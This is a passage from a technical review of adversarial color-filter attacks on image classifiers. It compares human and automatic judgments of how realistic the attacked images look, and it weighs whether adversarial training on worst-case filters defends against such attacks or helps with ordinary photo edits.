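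The images themselves were probably different as well. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet50, which cAdv almost always fools. SCOOTER's adversarially trained network is much harder to fool, and since cAdv has no limit on how far it may shift a color, it can keep increasing the shift until the network misclassifies the image. Fazlija and colleagues noticed stronger color patches in their images than in the original paper's examples. They suggest that the tougher classifier and a flattering choice of examples in the original paper could explain the difference.

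The tasks differed too. SCOOTER's participants had just read that unusual colors count as modification, knew that some of the pictures were edited, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by spotting them. A worker who sees two unrelated pictures for three seconds has much less information to judge them by. Running SCOOTER on cAdv images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 could show which difference matters most.

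For now, SCOOTER is the stronger evidence about whether an image looks modified when seen by itself, since it screened its participants and asked them that question directly. It shows that alert viewers easily recognize cAdv's images as modified when the attack has to beat a robust classifier, but leaves open whether casual viewers would notice the milder changes that are enough to fool an ordinary one.

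SCOOTER instructs participants to rate a picture as modified if someone has applied an Instagram or Snapchat filter. An AdvCF image that looks exactly like a filtered holiday photograph should therefore get a low rating, even though no one on a social network would find it suspicious. The published experiments do not apply SCOOTER to ACE or AdvCF, and ordinary filtered photographs would be a fairer baseline for these attacks. If people rated the attacked pictures as no stranger than those, the attacks could go unnoticed among the millions of edited pictures that people post.

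### What automatic scores can show

Paying people to judge images is slow and expensive, so many papers use programs instead. NIMA, the attractiveness model that AdvCF also attacked, needs only the image being scored. Other scores compare an attacked image with its original, and others compare a collection of attacked images with a collection of real ones.

When Zhao and colleagues attacked NIMA, they also applied the Instagram styles Nashville and Toaster to their 1,000 good photographs without any attack, as a control. NIMA classed only 1.7 and 1.6 percent of these as low quality, which they take as confirmation that the styles do not spoil a picture. Far more photographs were classed as low quality when AdvCF imitated the same styles, but here they attribute the low scores to errors by NIMA. They may well be right, but someone has to look at the pictures to know whether a low score reflects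 an ugly picture or an error. The user study did not include these Instagram-style versions of AdvCF.

Another reason a good NIMA score is weak evidence is that the model learned from ratings of ordinary photographs, few of which show objects in unnatural colors. It can detect that a picture has become dull or blurry, but there is no reason to expect it to detect that a dog is the wrong color. The automatic score in the ColorFool tests had the same weakness, and hardly changed when all of the attack's color limits were removed.

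Fazlija and colleagues checked several scores, though not NIMA, against human ratings and found that they performed poorly. The researchers combined eight measures, most of which compare collections of images, into one ranking. Natural Color Fool came first by a wide margin, although people had rated its images the least real. AdvPP, which people rated best, came second to last.

Part of this failure may come from the number of images, because one of the eight measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be higher for small collections. AdvPP had only about 240 successful images and Natural Color Fool about 2,700, and in general the attacks with fewer images had worse distances. The paper does not discuss this. A measure that depends so heavily on how often an attack succeeds is a poor guide to how its images look.

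Scores that compare each image with its original did little better. The researchers tested fifteen of them, including the widely used SSIM and LPIPS. The best overall was TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality. Its agreement with people's ranking of the images, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.46 for hue shifts, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv. Some of this weakness comes from having too few human ratings, since Natural Color Fool's images received fewer than two each on average. Too few ratings doesn't explain TOPIQ's result of only 0.10 for AdvPP, whose images received about ten each.

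A general-purpose AI model did better than these formulas. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, almost the same instructions as the human participants and had it rate every image. The table shows its average ratings and how often it gave an attacked image a negative rating.

| Attack | GPT-4o's average | Rated as modified (%) | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
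| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 94.7 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2 | −1.67 |
| Hue shifts | −0.91 | 89.1 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7 | −1.39 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o recognized images from the first four attacks, including all three color attacks, as modified about nine times out of ten. It gave 95.8 percent of the real photographs a positive rating, so it was not flagging every image. But it rated most of AdvPP's images as real, while people on average leaned toward "modified". A researcher can therefore use such a model to rule out a conspicuous attack for about $5, while a study with people costs roughly £215. If the model does not flag the images, the study with people is still necessary.

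Scores that measure the distance to the original are still useful for showing how far an attack moved the pixels, or whether a new setting makes the same attack gentler. But a larger distance does not always mean a less realistic picture, as the Mechanical Turk scores for cAdv and enlarged noise show.

### Do people still see the same object?

People must still give an adversarial image its original label, because otherwise the classifier's new label may be correct. SCOOTER's formal definition therefore requires that the label people would choose most often be the same before and after the attack. This requirement is lenient. If 95 percent of people call the original a lemon and only 40 percent do after the attack, the image still passes as long as no other label gets more votes.

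None of the three studies tested whether people could still identify the object in the picture. Participants in SCOOTER rated how modified a picture looked, and the Mechanical Turk workers chose the more realistic or more acceptable of two pictures. This omission is probably harmless for most recolored photographs. cAdv leaves the lightness channel unchanged, so every outline and shadow stays in place, and a car on a blue road still looks like a car. The omission matters more for an attack like ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

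Recoloring can still change an image's correct label when color helps define the class. ImageNet has separate labels for lemons and oranges, and for red and gray foxes. One of SCOOTER's example photographs shows a "green lizard" that Natural Color Fool turned prominently red. Some people would no longer call that animal a green lizard, but a classifier that also stopped using that label would be counted as fooled.

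SCOOTER's choice of photographs does prevent a related kind of false success. A picture of a teddy bear in a cradle has two correct labels, so an attack could appear to succeed by changing the classifier's answer from one to the other. The researchers used an earlier project's corrected labels to remove all such pictures.

Checking the labels directly would not be hard. Viewers could see one attacked image at a time and choose among the original label, the classifier's wrong answer, a few similar classes and "none of these". The untouched photographs would need the same test, because untrained viewers often can't tell a merganser from another duck even in its natural colors.

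## Does training on worst-case filters stop filter attacks?

Training on worst-case filters makes filter attacks fail more often but does not stop them. When Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on AdvCF images, it still mislabeled 46 percent of newly attacked photographs, compared with 93 percent for a classifier without this training. The AdvCF-trained classifier remained almost defenseless against noise.

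### Training against the worst filter

AdvCF suits adversarial training because its bound $\varepsilon$ specifies which filters the classifier has to withstand. If $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\theta$ for the filter's parameters, the training objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\theta \in [1/K,\; \varepsilon/K]^K} J\big(w, F_\theta(x), y\big)\Big]$$

where $F_\theta(x)$ is the filtered photograph, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss. This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with filter parameters in place of changes to single pixels. Training alternates between the two problems:

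1. With the weights fixed, AdvCF searches within the parameter limits for a filter that makes the classifier fail.
2. With the filter fixed, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the classifier does better on the filtered photograph, which keeps its original label.

A classifier might mislabel a frog when a filter turns its greens yellow. After some training on yellowish frogs, that filter no longer works, but the next search may find one that darkens the mid-tones instead. The search therefore has to start again each time a photograph comes up in training. It finds a harmful filter, but not necessarily the worst one.

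The search also makes training expensive. With 50 steps per photograph, the computer calculates about 51 gradients where ordinary training needs one.

### The AdvCF experiment

Zhao and colleagues ran this training on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training photographs for 30 epochs (complete passes through the set), with 50 attack steps, $K = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 8$. They saved versions of the network during training, chose the one with the best accuracy on 500 unaltered test photographs, and evaluated it on the other 9,500.

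For comparison, they trained a classifier on noise generated by seven steps of I-FGSM with a bound of 8/255. The filter's bound also contains the number 8, but it allows a value to change by up to 122 out of 255, while the noise can change it by at most 8. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Training | Original photographs | I-FGSM noise | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
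| On noise | 86.7 | 49.6 | 16.5 |
| On AdvCF images | 87.2 | 5.5 | 54.0 |

The two kinds of training worked about equally well against the attack each classifier had trained on, and they lowered accuracy on original photographs by about the same amount. After an AdvCF attack, the AdvCF-trained classifier still correctly labeled roughly 62 percent of the photographs it had labeled correctly before. For the noise-trained classifier under noise, the figure was 57 percent.

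Zhao and colleagues also observed that AdvCF generally needs stronger color changes to fool the trained classifier than to fool the original one. Successful attacks may therefore produce stranger-looking pictures, a benefit of the training that accuracy figures don't measure.

Training on either noise or filters gives little protection against the other. Noise training raised accuracy under AdvCF by about 9 points, while filter training gave no protection against noise and may have done slight harm. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks can reduce accuracy to 5.5 percent or lower on the filter-trained classifier and to 16.5 percent or lower on the noise-trained one.

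### Why the protection doesn't carry over

Filter training and noise training use very different sets of images. A filter changes all equal values in a channel the same way, so it cannot produce the irregular grain of a noise attack at any $\varepsilon$. Noise can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately, whereas a filter made of three 64-piece curves has 192 parameters. Filter training therefore does not expose the classifier to most of the directions in which noise can change an image.

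Noise training does not cover the large color changes that filters can make. It makes the classifier's answer stable for changes of up to 8 steps, but AdvCF is certain to stay within that range only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.13, according to the conversion from $\varepsilon$ to color shifts. At $\varepsilon = 8$, most of the stronger filters far exceed this 8-step range.

The same reasoning applies when the attacker uses a looser filter than the defender trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested their classifier with other settings and found that accuracy fell as $\varepsilon$ rose and, at a fixed $\varepsilon$, as $K$ rose.

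The effect of $K$ follows from how the filter spaces nest. An 8-piece curve is also a 64-piece curve whose parameters are equal in groups of eight, and the limits scale to match. Training with 64 pieces therefore covers every edit an attacker could make with 8, 16 or 32 pieces, but not every edit possible with 128. A defender should choose the highest $K$ and $\varepsilon$ an attacker might plausibly use, though a wider range of filters is harder to learn.

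### How far to trust the 54 percent

The 54 percent is best read as an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under filters with these bounds, because a better search could find filters that AdvCF missed. AdvCF always starts from the unfiltered photograph. The August 2022 version of the paper reports no restarts from other curves and no stronger attack designed for the trained classifier. Both training and testing used AdvCF, so the classifier may have learned to resist this particular search.

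Restarts would need carefully chosen starting curves. Curves with independently drawn parameters mostly stay near the diagonal, close to where AdvCF already starts. Starting from several strongly bent curves, such as one that darkens the red channel and another that brightens it, would be a harder test. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, restarts made little difference for noise, but that may not hold for filters.

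The I-FGSM attack used for the noise column was probably not at full strength. The ordinary classifier kept 7.8 percent accuracy, whereas an undefended network in another CIFAR-10 study dropped to 0.0 percent under noise with the same bound, though the networks differ. If the attack was weak, the noise-trained classifier's 49.6 percent is somewhat too high, and the conclusion that filter training doesn't stop noise would get stronger.

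The experiment also used only one network design, WideResNet-34, and very small images. Each channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, so each of the 64 pieces of a filter curve adjusts an average of 16. In a 299-by-299 image, each piece adjusts about 1,400. The filter can therefore single out small groups of pixels much more easily in CIFAR-10 images, which makes it hard to predict how well the training would work on larger ones. Zhao and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because they considered adversarial training on ImageNet an open problem.

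The AdvCF-trained classifier was tested on AdvCF and I-FGSM, but not on cAdv, ColorFool or ReColorAdv. The experiment therefore supports a claim about one filter family, and extending it to recoloring in general would require tests on the other three attacks.

### Noise training against other color attacks

The ColorFool paper tests adversarial training, but the adversarial images used for training contained noise rather than new colors. Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked a ResNet110 that had been trained on original and I-FGSM versions of CIFAR-10 images, with an extra loss meant to keep the classes apart inside the network. These defenses cut I-FGSM's success rate from 96.9 to 50.0 percent. The success rate rose from 99.4 to 99.9 percent for ColorFool and from 86.7 to 96.6 percent for random hue shifts.

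ColorFool's near-perfect score is less informative than it looks, because the attack keeps trying stronger shifts until one works. A more robust classifier might only force it to make larger changes, and Shamsabadi and colleagues don't report whether the changes were larger.

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained on images recolored by their own attack, ReColorAdv. They took a ResNet-32 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 50 more epochs on batches that were half original and half attacked images. The attack ran for 100 steps in training and 300 in testing, whereas the AdvCF experiments did not use a longer search in testing than in training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

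| Training | Original photographs | ReColorAdv | Noise (8/255) | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| On noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| On both combined | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| TRADES, on noise | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 |

Here noise training protected against recoloring slightly better than training on the recoloring itself. TRADES, a form of noise training that balances accuracy on original and attacked images, did better still, though it used a different network. Laidlaw and Feizi say noise training helps against recoloring because both attacks change pixel values without moving the pixels. A classifier trained on an attack that moves pixels was only 8.0 percent accurate under ReColorAdv.

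Noise training helped only a little against AdvCF, most likely because AdvCF can make larger changes than ReColorAdv. The RGB version of ReColorAdv can change values by at most about 25 steps out of 255, and the noise-trained network kept 74.9 percent accuracy against it. AdvCF can change values by up to 122 steps. Hue shifts and ColorFool can make even larger changes, and noise training did not help against them.

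Training on both attacks together gave lower accuracy than training on noise alone under every attack in the table. Under ReColorAdv, it gave less than half the accuracy of training on ReColorAdv alone. The network stayed accurate on original photographs, which suggests that it learned mostly from the unaltered half of each batch and made little progress on the more difficult, altered half. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained on ReColorAdv with all pictures converted to gray, which lowered accuracy under the attack from 45.8 to 38.9 percent.

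More recent results also show that training on noise helps against ReColorAdv-type attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a classifier trained on L-infinity noise kept 56.3 percent accuracy under a recoloring attack that it had not trained on. Adding a regularization term to the training loss raised this to 70.0 percent at the highest weight tested. But it also lowered accuracy on original images from 85.5 to 78.0 percent, and accuracy under the noise itself from 51.0 to 40.6 percent.

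The evidence for cAdv comes from noise-trained networks and is mixed. In the SCOOTER tests, a noise-trained ResNet-50 resisted most cAdv attacks but few Natural Color Fool attacks. When Jiang and colleagues tested four adversarially trained networks on cAdv images made against an ordinary ViT-B, error rates were 12 to 14 points higher than on unaltered photographs. That test measures only transfer, and an attacker with the defended networks' gradients would probably do better.

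### Training on several color changes at once

A defender rarely knows which color edit an attacker will use. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces generalized adversarial training (GAT), which trains a classifier on combinations of six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation, and L-infinity noise. Each of the first five has a single setting, such as an angle on the color wheel for hue, which the attacker adjusts by the usual stepping and clipping.

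The order of the changes matters. If a pixel has a value of 0.4, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.5 for contrast gives 0.9, while the reverse order gives 0.8. The strongest form of the attack also searches for the most harmful order.

Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a noise-trained network. They trained on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, which took about three days on 64 graphics processors. The table shows a ResNet50's percent accuracy on ImageNet.

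| Training | Original photographs | Hue | Hue and saturation | All five changes | All five plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| On noise | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| GAT | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

GAT helps a lot when the attacker combines many changes. But against hue changes alone, its total accuracy is about the same as ordinary training's, because the 16 points it loses on original photographs cancel the gain. The noise-trained network did worse than the ordinary one in every test without noise, which fits the idea that noise training helps only against fairly small color changes.

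GAT used seven attack steps for each of the six changes, or 42 in all, close to the 50 in the AdvCF experiment. Training against AdvCF on ImageNet should therefore be feasible for a well-equipped laboratory, especially if it starts from a noise-trained network. The main GAT experiments do not include cAdv, ACE or AdvCF. Their results may not apply to a tone curve, which can brighten dark reds while darkening light blues. No single brightness or contrast setting can do both.

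Another approach is to limit how different an image looks instead of listing the permitted edits. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, trains a classifier on the worst image within a given LPIPS distance of the original, a measure of visual difference computed from a neural network's activations. Its tests on CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes include ReColorAdv, an attack not used in training. In principle, the worst image could combine recoloring, noise and small movements, so the defender doesn't have to choose among them.

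In CIFAR-10 tests by Hsiung and colleagues, however, two networks trained this way kept only 17.5 and 12.2 percent accuracy under the five combined changes, while an ordinary network kept 44.2 percent and GAT about 66 percent. GAT had an advantage because it had trained on exactly these changes, but the results also show that a small perceptual distance doesn't cover large shifts in hue or brightness.

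*TaFD* (2026) proposes a defense against several kinds of attack and cites the AdvCF paper, but the citation doesn't show that the defense withstands AdvCF. Huang and colleagues came closer to filter training on larger pictures when they fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on original photographs mixed with 6,000 images from their lightness attack, ALA. They prepared the attacked images in advance, so this was not full adversarial training. They tested the fine-tuned classifier only on ordinary changes in lightness, so the experiment doesn't show whether it resists ALA.

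## Does that training help with ordinary photo edits?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would involve training a classifier on worst-case filters and scoring it on photos that people edited for aesthetic reasons. Zhao and colleagues suggest at the end of the AdvCF paper that training on AdvCF images might make classifiers more robust to natural color variation, but they leave this to future work. The closest experiment is the fine-tuning test by Huang and colleagues, which covered only lightness and did not use full adversarial training.

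Indirect evidence can still narrow the answer. If ordinary edits rarely cause errors, there are few errors for the training to prevent. The training also gives no assurance about edits that the AdvCF filter cannot make.

### How much Instagram filters hurt

In the AdvCF paper, the ordinary Nashville and Toaster filters lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 8.9 and 7.3 points, about a tenth of the drop caused by the curves optimized to imitate them.

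In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test, applying 20 popular Instagram filters to every photograph in ImageNet to create ImageNet-Instagram. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet50 and of IBN, a variant with extra layers that reduce differences in style. The figures for the ten milder filters are calculated from the two rows above them.

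| Photographs | ResNet50 | IBN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 77.4 |
| All 20 filters, average | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Ten most harmful filters | 62.4 | 65.2 |
| Ten milder filters | 72.0 | 73.9 |

For ResNet50, the loss was 29.0 points under Toaster and 21.1 under Gotham, but only about 5 under a filter named 1977, which changes the colors slightly. Without Toaster and Gotham, the average loss would be about 7 points. Wu and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals before and after filtering, and found that the filters that changed these signals most caused the most errors.

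Toaster lowered accuracy by 29 points in this test but by only 7 in the AdvCF paper. Part of the gap may come from the photographs, since the classifier in the AdvCF paper was much more accurate on the unedited originals. The filters probably differed too. Zhao and colleagues used a plug-in for the image editor GIMP, and two programs can imitate the same Instagram filter at very different strengths.

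### Newer models and phone cameras

ResNet50 dates from 2015, and newer models seem to cope better with simple edits. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million unlabeled pictures. They changed the brightness or contrast of photographs and averaged the results over several strengths. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes.

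| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |

On ImageNet, DINOv2 lost less than a point. Of nine edits, these two harmed CLIP the least, while a blur resembling frosted glass lowered its score by 9.4 points. Brightness changes did more harm on Food101, perhaps because many dishes have similar shapes and differ mainly in color and tone.

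These results don't show how the models would handle Toaster, because an Instagram filter combines several effects. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 on filtered or professionally retouched photographs.

Phones also edit every picture before the owner sees it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern phone and once with an older digital camera. They then had models use one photograph from each pair to search a collection for the other. Some models nearly always succeeded when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the matching photograph. Success could drop below 85 percent when the rest came from the same type of camera as the search photograph, because the models partly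 matched cameras instead of subjects.

CLIP-type models were the most affected. The test doesn't isolate color processing, since phones and older cameras also differ in their lenses and sensors. It also measures how well a model finds matching pictures, which can get worse even when the model would still label each picture correctly.

### Which edits can the AdvCF filter make?

Zhao and colleagues don't compare their filter space with ordinary edits. Their formula makes the comparison possible, although nobody has checked the following results on photographs. Assume that red, green and blue each have their own curve, as is most likely in AdvCF. An edit then lies exactly inside the filter space if it meets these conditions:

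- The new value of each channel depends only on the old value of that channel.
- The curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and consists of $K$ equally wide straight pieces.
- The steepest piece is at most $\varepsilon$ times as steep as the flattest.

The last condition follows from the limits on the parameters, which set the slopes of the pieces.

A typical contrast boost is well within the limit of $\varepsilon = 8$ that Zhao and colleagues used in training. For example, an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5 in the mid-tones and 0.5 in the shadows and highlights has a slope ratio of 3. Another common edit darkens a picture by squaring every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Four straight pieces with slopes of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 follow that curve to within 4 steps out of 255, and their ratio is 7, which is also within the limit.

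The filter can reproduce tints except in the brightest highlights. For example, an editor might warm a picture by lowering all blue values by 20 percent, which turns white slightly yellow. The filter has to leave white unchanged, but it can match this edit over the lower nine tenths of the blue range with a slope of 0.8, then use a slope of 2.8 for the rest.

Many vintage filters turn black into dark gray for a faded look. The filter cannot change pure black, but it can imitate the look by rising steeply through the darkest values and following the faded curve from there. If the edit raises black to $b$ and leaves white unchanged, the faded curve is $b + (1-b)x$. With 64 pieces, a steep rise over the first $m$ of them requires

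$$\varepsilon \ge 1 + \frac{64\,b}{m(1-b)}$$

For $b = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, two pieces are enough, so only the eight darkest of the 256 brightness levels are wrong, which few viewers would notice. For $b = 0.4$, seven pieces are needed and the 28 darkest levels are wrong, which would be obvious in a night scene.

Lowering the contrast causes the same problem at both ends of the range. Liu and colleagues' contrast edit shrinks every value's distance from the picture's average to 70 percent of its original size at the mildest setting and 30 percent at the strongest. If the average is mid-gray, an AdvCF curve at $\varepsilon = 8$ fails to match the mildest edit at eight levels on each end. It fails to match the strongest at 44 levels on each end, about a third of the scale in total.

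Applying a separate curve to each channel cannot reproduce edits that mix the channels, at any $\varepsilon$. For example, removing half the color from a picture changes a red brick from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to about (0.46, 0.26, 0.26) but leaves a gray wall at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The red value of 0.6 would have to become 0.46 in the brick and stay 0.6 in the wall, and no single curve can do both. Sepia has the same problem, because it turns the picture gray before tinting it.

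| Edit | Can the AdvCF filter make it at ε = 8? |
|---|---|
| More contrast | Yes, up to a slope ratio of 8 |
| Lighter or darker mid-tones | Yes, closely |
| Warm or cool tint | Yes, except near white |
| Faded blacks | Only a slight fade, and never in pure black |
| Less contrast | Only a slight reduction |
| Less color, black and white, sepia | No |
| Hue shift | No |
| Dark corners, glow, retouching of one spot | No |
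| Blur, sharpening, film grain | No |

Most popular filters include an edit from the bottom half of this table. According to Wu and colleagues, Gotham and Willow remove the color, and Amaro brightens the center and darkens the borders. All five filters that Baia and colleagues imitated change how vivid the colors are, and one of them, Gingham, also adds a soft white glow. The AdvCF filter can copy part of such a look, since a steeper curve also makes most colors more vivid. But it can't come close to copying Gotham, the second most harmful filter for which Wu and colleagues give a figure.

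### Reasons to expect a benefit

In principle, worst-case training can prepare a classifier for any edit inside the filter space without anyone having to list the edits in advance. If a classifier gives the right label under the most harmful filter for a photograph, it also gives the right label under every other filter in the space, including any that a photographer might choose.

This guarantee is weak. The AdvCF-trained classifier was only 54 percent accurate under the attack, so the guarantee covers about half of the photographs at most. Ordinary classifiers were already much more accurate than that under most real filters, though they were tested on different photographs. Any practical benefit would have to come from photographs the guarantee doesn't cover.

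A more promising argument is that the training could make the classifier less dependent on color in general. If it has to recognize yellow, brown and bluish versions of a frog, it may come to rely on the frog's outline. That would also help it recognize a sepia frog, even though the AdvCF filter cannot produce sepia. Protection sometimes extends beyond the changes used in training. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, for example, noise training protected against ReColorAdv at least as well as training on ReColorAdv itself.

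### The price on unedited photographs

The most serious objection to this training is that it lowers accuracy on unedited pictures. AdvCF training lowered it by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10, while the 20 Instagram filters lowered ResNet50's accuracy by an average of 8.9 points. These figures come from different photographs and networks. Assuming that the training would also lower accuracy by 8.4 points on ImageNet may be optimistic, because Hsiung and colleagues' training on several color changes plus noise lowered it by 16 points there.

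The trained classifier could then lose only another half point under the average filter before it fell behind an untrained one. The untrained classifier loses 5 points under the 1977 filter, so the trained one would do worse there even if the filter had no effect on it. Only a strong filter leaves much room for improvement. Under Toaster, a trained classifier that the filter did not affect would be 20.6 points ahead.

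Few collections consist entirely of such pictures. If a share $q$ of the photographs has a filter as harmful as Toaster and the rest are unedited, the classifier without this training loses $29q$ points of accuracy overall, and the one with it loses 8.4. The training therefore improves overall accuracy only if $q$ is greater than 8.4/29, or about 29 percent, even assuming that the filter causes the trained classifier no further loss.

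A smaller drop in accuracy under filters doesn't by itself show that the training helps. A classifier that falls from 67 to 65 percent accuracy drops less than one that falls from 76 to 68 percent, but it still makes more errors on the filtered photographs.

Training with a smaller bound than $\varepsilon = 8$ might reduce this downside. At $\varepsilon = 2$, a value can move by at most 44 steps out of 255, which is still clearly visible. Training would then include fewer extreme colors that hardly any photographer would choose.

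Worst-case (adversarial) training can also make a classifier more sensitive to ordinary color changes. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) describes a test in which every pixel of a picture was replaced with the picture's average color. Adversarially trained networks labeled these single-color pictures more accurately than ordinary networks did, so they had learned to use average color as a clue. They also lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when colors were changed, and the loss varied more from color to color.

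That result probably doesn't apply to AdvCF training. The networks were robust to adversarial noise, which barely alters a picture's average color, so the color remained a reliable clue throughout training. AdvCF usually shifts the average color, which should make a classifier less likely to rely on it. Still, the result shows that robustness to a worst case doesn't always help with natural variation and can even make a classifier handle it less well.

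### Random edits or the worst ones?

Many training programs already apply random color changes, which add almost no computation, so worst-case training has to beat random augmentation as well as ordinary training. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) compared worst-case training with random augmentation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used ten kinds of edit, including brightness, contrast, grayscale conversion and stronger red, green or blue, with 211 settings in total. Combining three edits at a time gives about 9.4 million possibilities.

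One network was trained on random combinations of edits. For two others, the program repeatedly searched for the combination the current network did worst on and added it to the training edits. One search was random and the other used an evolutionary algorithm. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six training runs. The hue shifts are the ones used in Hosseini and Poovendran's attack.

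| Training | Original digits | Worst combination found | Hue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 12.2 | 97.9 |
| Random combinations | 99.3 | 92.7 | 98.5 |
| Worst combinations, random search | 99.2 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| Worst combinations, evolutionary search | 99.3 | 97.7 | 97.1 |

Random training accounted for about 94 percent of the improvement in the worst case, and searching for the worst combinations added the remaining 5 points. But on the hue shifts, which already did little harm, random training worked best, and both kinds of worst-case training did slightly worse than no special training. These differences are only about a point, and the last network's results varied by 1.6 points between runs.

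Digits are a poor substitute for photographs because people can read them without color. Volpi and Murino also looked for one combination that harmed the whole collection, whereas AdvCF finds a separate filter for each picture. Still, the experiment is consistent with the concern that worst-case training mostly improves worst-case performance. Volpi and Murino, however, also tested other classification tasks and the outlining of objects in street scenes, and they conclude that their training makes models more robust to unfamiliar kinds of images in general.

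Random augmentation helps with color changes in photographs too. Hu and Shi report in *Impact of Color Variation* that several general training methods made ResNet50 more accurate on their tinted pictures. One was AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly edited copies of each photograph. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without strong augmentation, and the version trained with it retained less information about how a picture had been processed.

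For AdvCF's own filter, a fair comparison would use bold, smooth random curves, since independently drawn parameters hardly change the picture.

### Training on the filters themselves

If a defender knows which filters people use, the simplest approach is to train on photographs edited with them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on their filtered photographs and also on a sample 1/200 the size, with about six pictures for each combination of class and filter. They then tested it on filtered versions of photographs it had not trained on.

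| Method | Accuracy over the 20 filters (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 67.2 |
| De-stylization module, small sample | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small sample | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning, full set | 74.5 |
| A separately fine-tuned network for each filter | 75.6 |

Fine-tuning on the full set recovered 7.3 of the 8.9 points lost to the filters. Even the small sample recovered 5.3 points, and neither method needed a search for harmful filters. These results are the benchmark that AdvCF training would have to approach.

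The de-stylization module in the table leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and tries to cancel the filter's effect on its internal signals. A pretrained network first processes the photograph, and a small additional network uses the result to calculate a scale $\gamma_i$ and a shift $\beta_i$ for each channel $i$ of the signals. The module then computes

$$g(v)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{v_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \beta_i, \qquad v^* = v + g(v)$$

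where $v_i$ is the signal in channel $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation in that picture. The corrected signal $v^*$ goes on to the next layers. Adding the correction to the original signal is essential. When Wu and colleagues left out the original signal in a simpler version, accuracy fell to 36.2 percent.

The module's advantage appeared when they trained it on only half of ImageNet's classes. On the other half, it raised accuracy from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, while fine-tuning the whole network lowered it to 60.0 percent. The module had evidently learned to correct for filters regardless of what the picture showed. A generator that tried to restore the picture's original style left the classifier with only 35.5 percent accuracy, probably because it introduced flaws of its own.

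The benefit was mainly on strong filters. An earlier version of the module, built into IBN, improved accuracy by 5.1 points on the ten most harmful filters. The published averages imply that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on the other ten.

Wu and colleagues used the same 20 filters for training and testing, so these results don't show how well a classifier would handle a new filter. Instagram alone had 40 filters at the time, and people also adjust pictures by hand. AdvCF training doesn't depend on a list of filters, so it has the best chance of helping when a filter is new.

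### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train several copies of one network on the same photographs and vary only the edits. A hundred ImageNet classes at normal resolution would keep the cost manageable, and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 would be a poor substitute. The comparison needs at least these versions:

| Version | Edits used in training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
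| Standard augmentation | Random brightness, contrast, saturation and hue |
| Random curves | Bold, smooth curves drawn from the AdvCF filter space |
| Worst-case curves | AdvCF at ε = 2, 4 and 8 |
| Known filters | Half of a large set of Instagram-style filters |

The most informative comparison is between training with random curves and training with worst-case curves at the same $\varepsilon$. Both use the same filter space, so a difference in results would measure the value of the search. Computing time must also be equal. Random curves need no search, so the model trained on them should get more training if it continues to improve.

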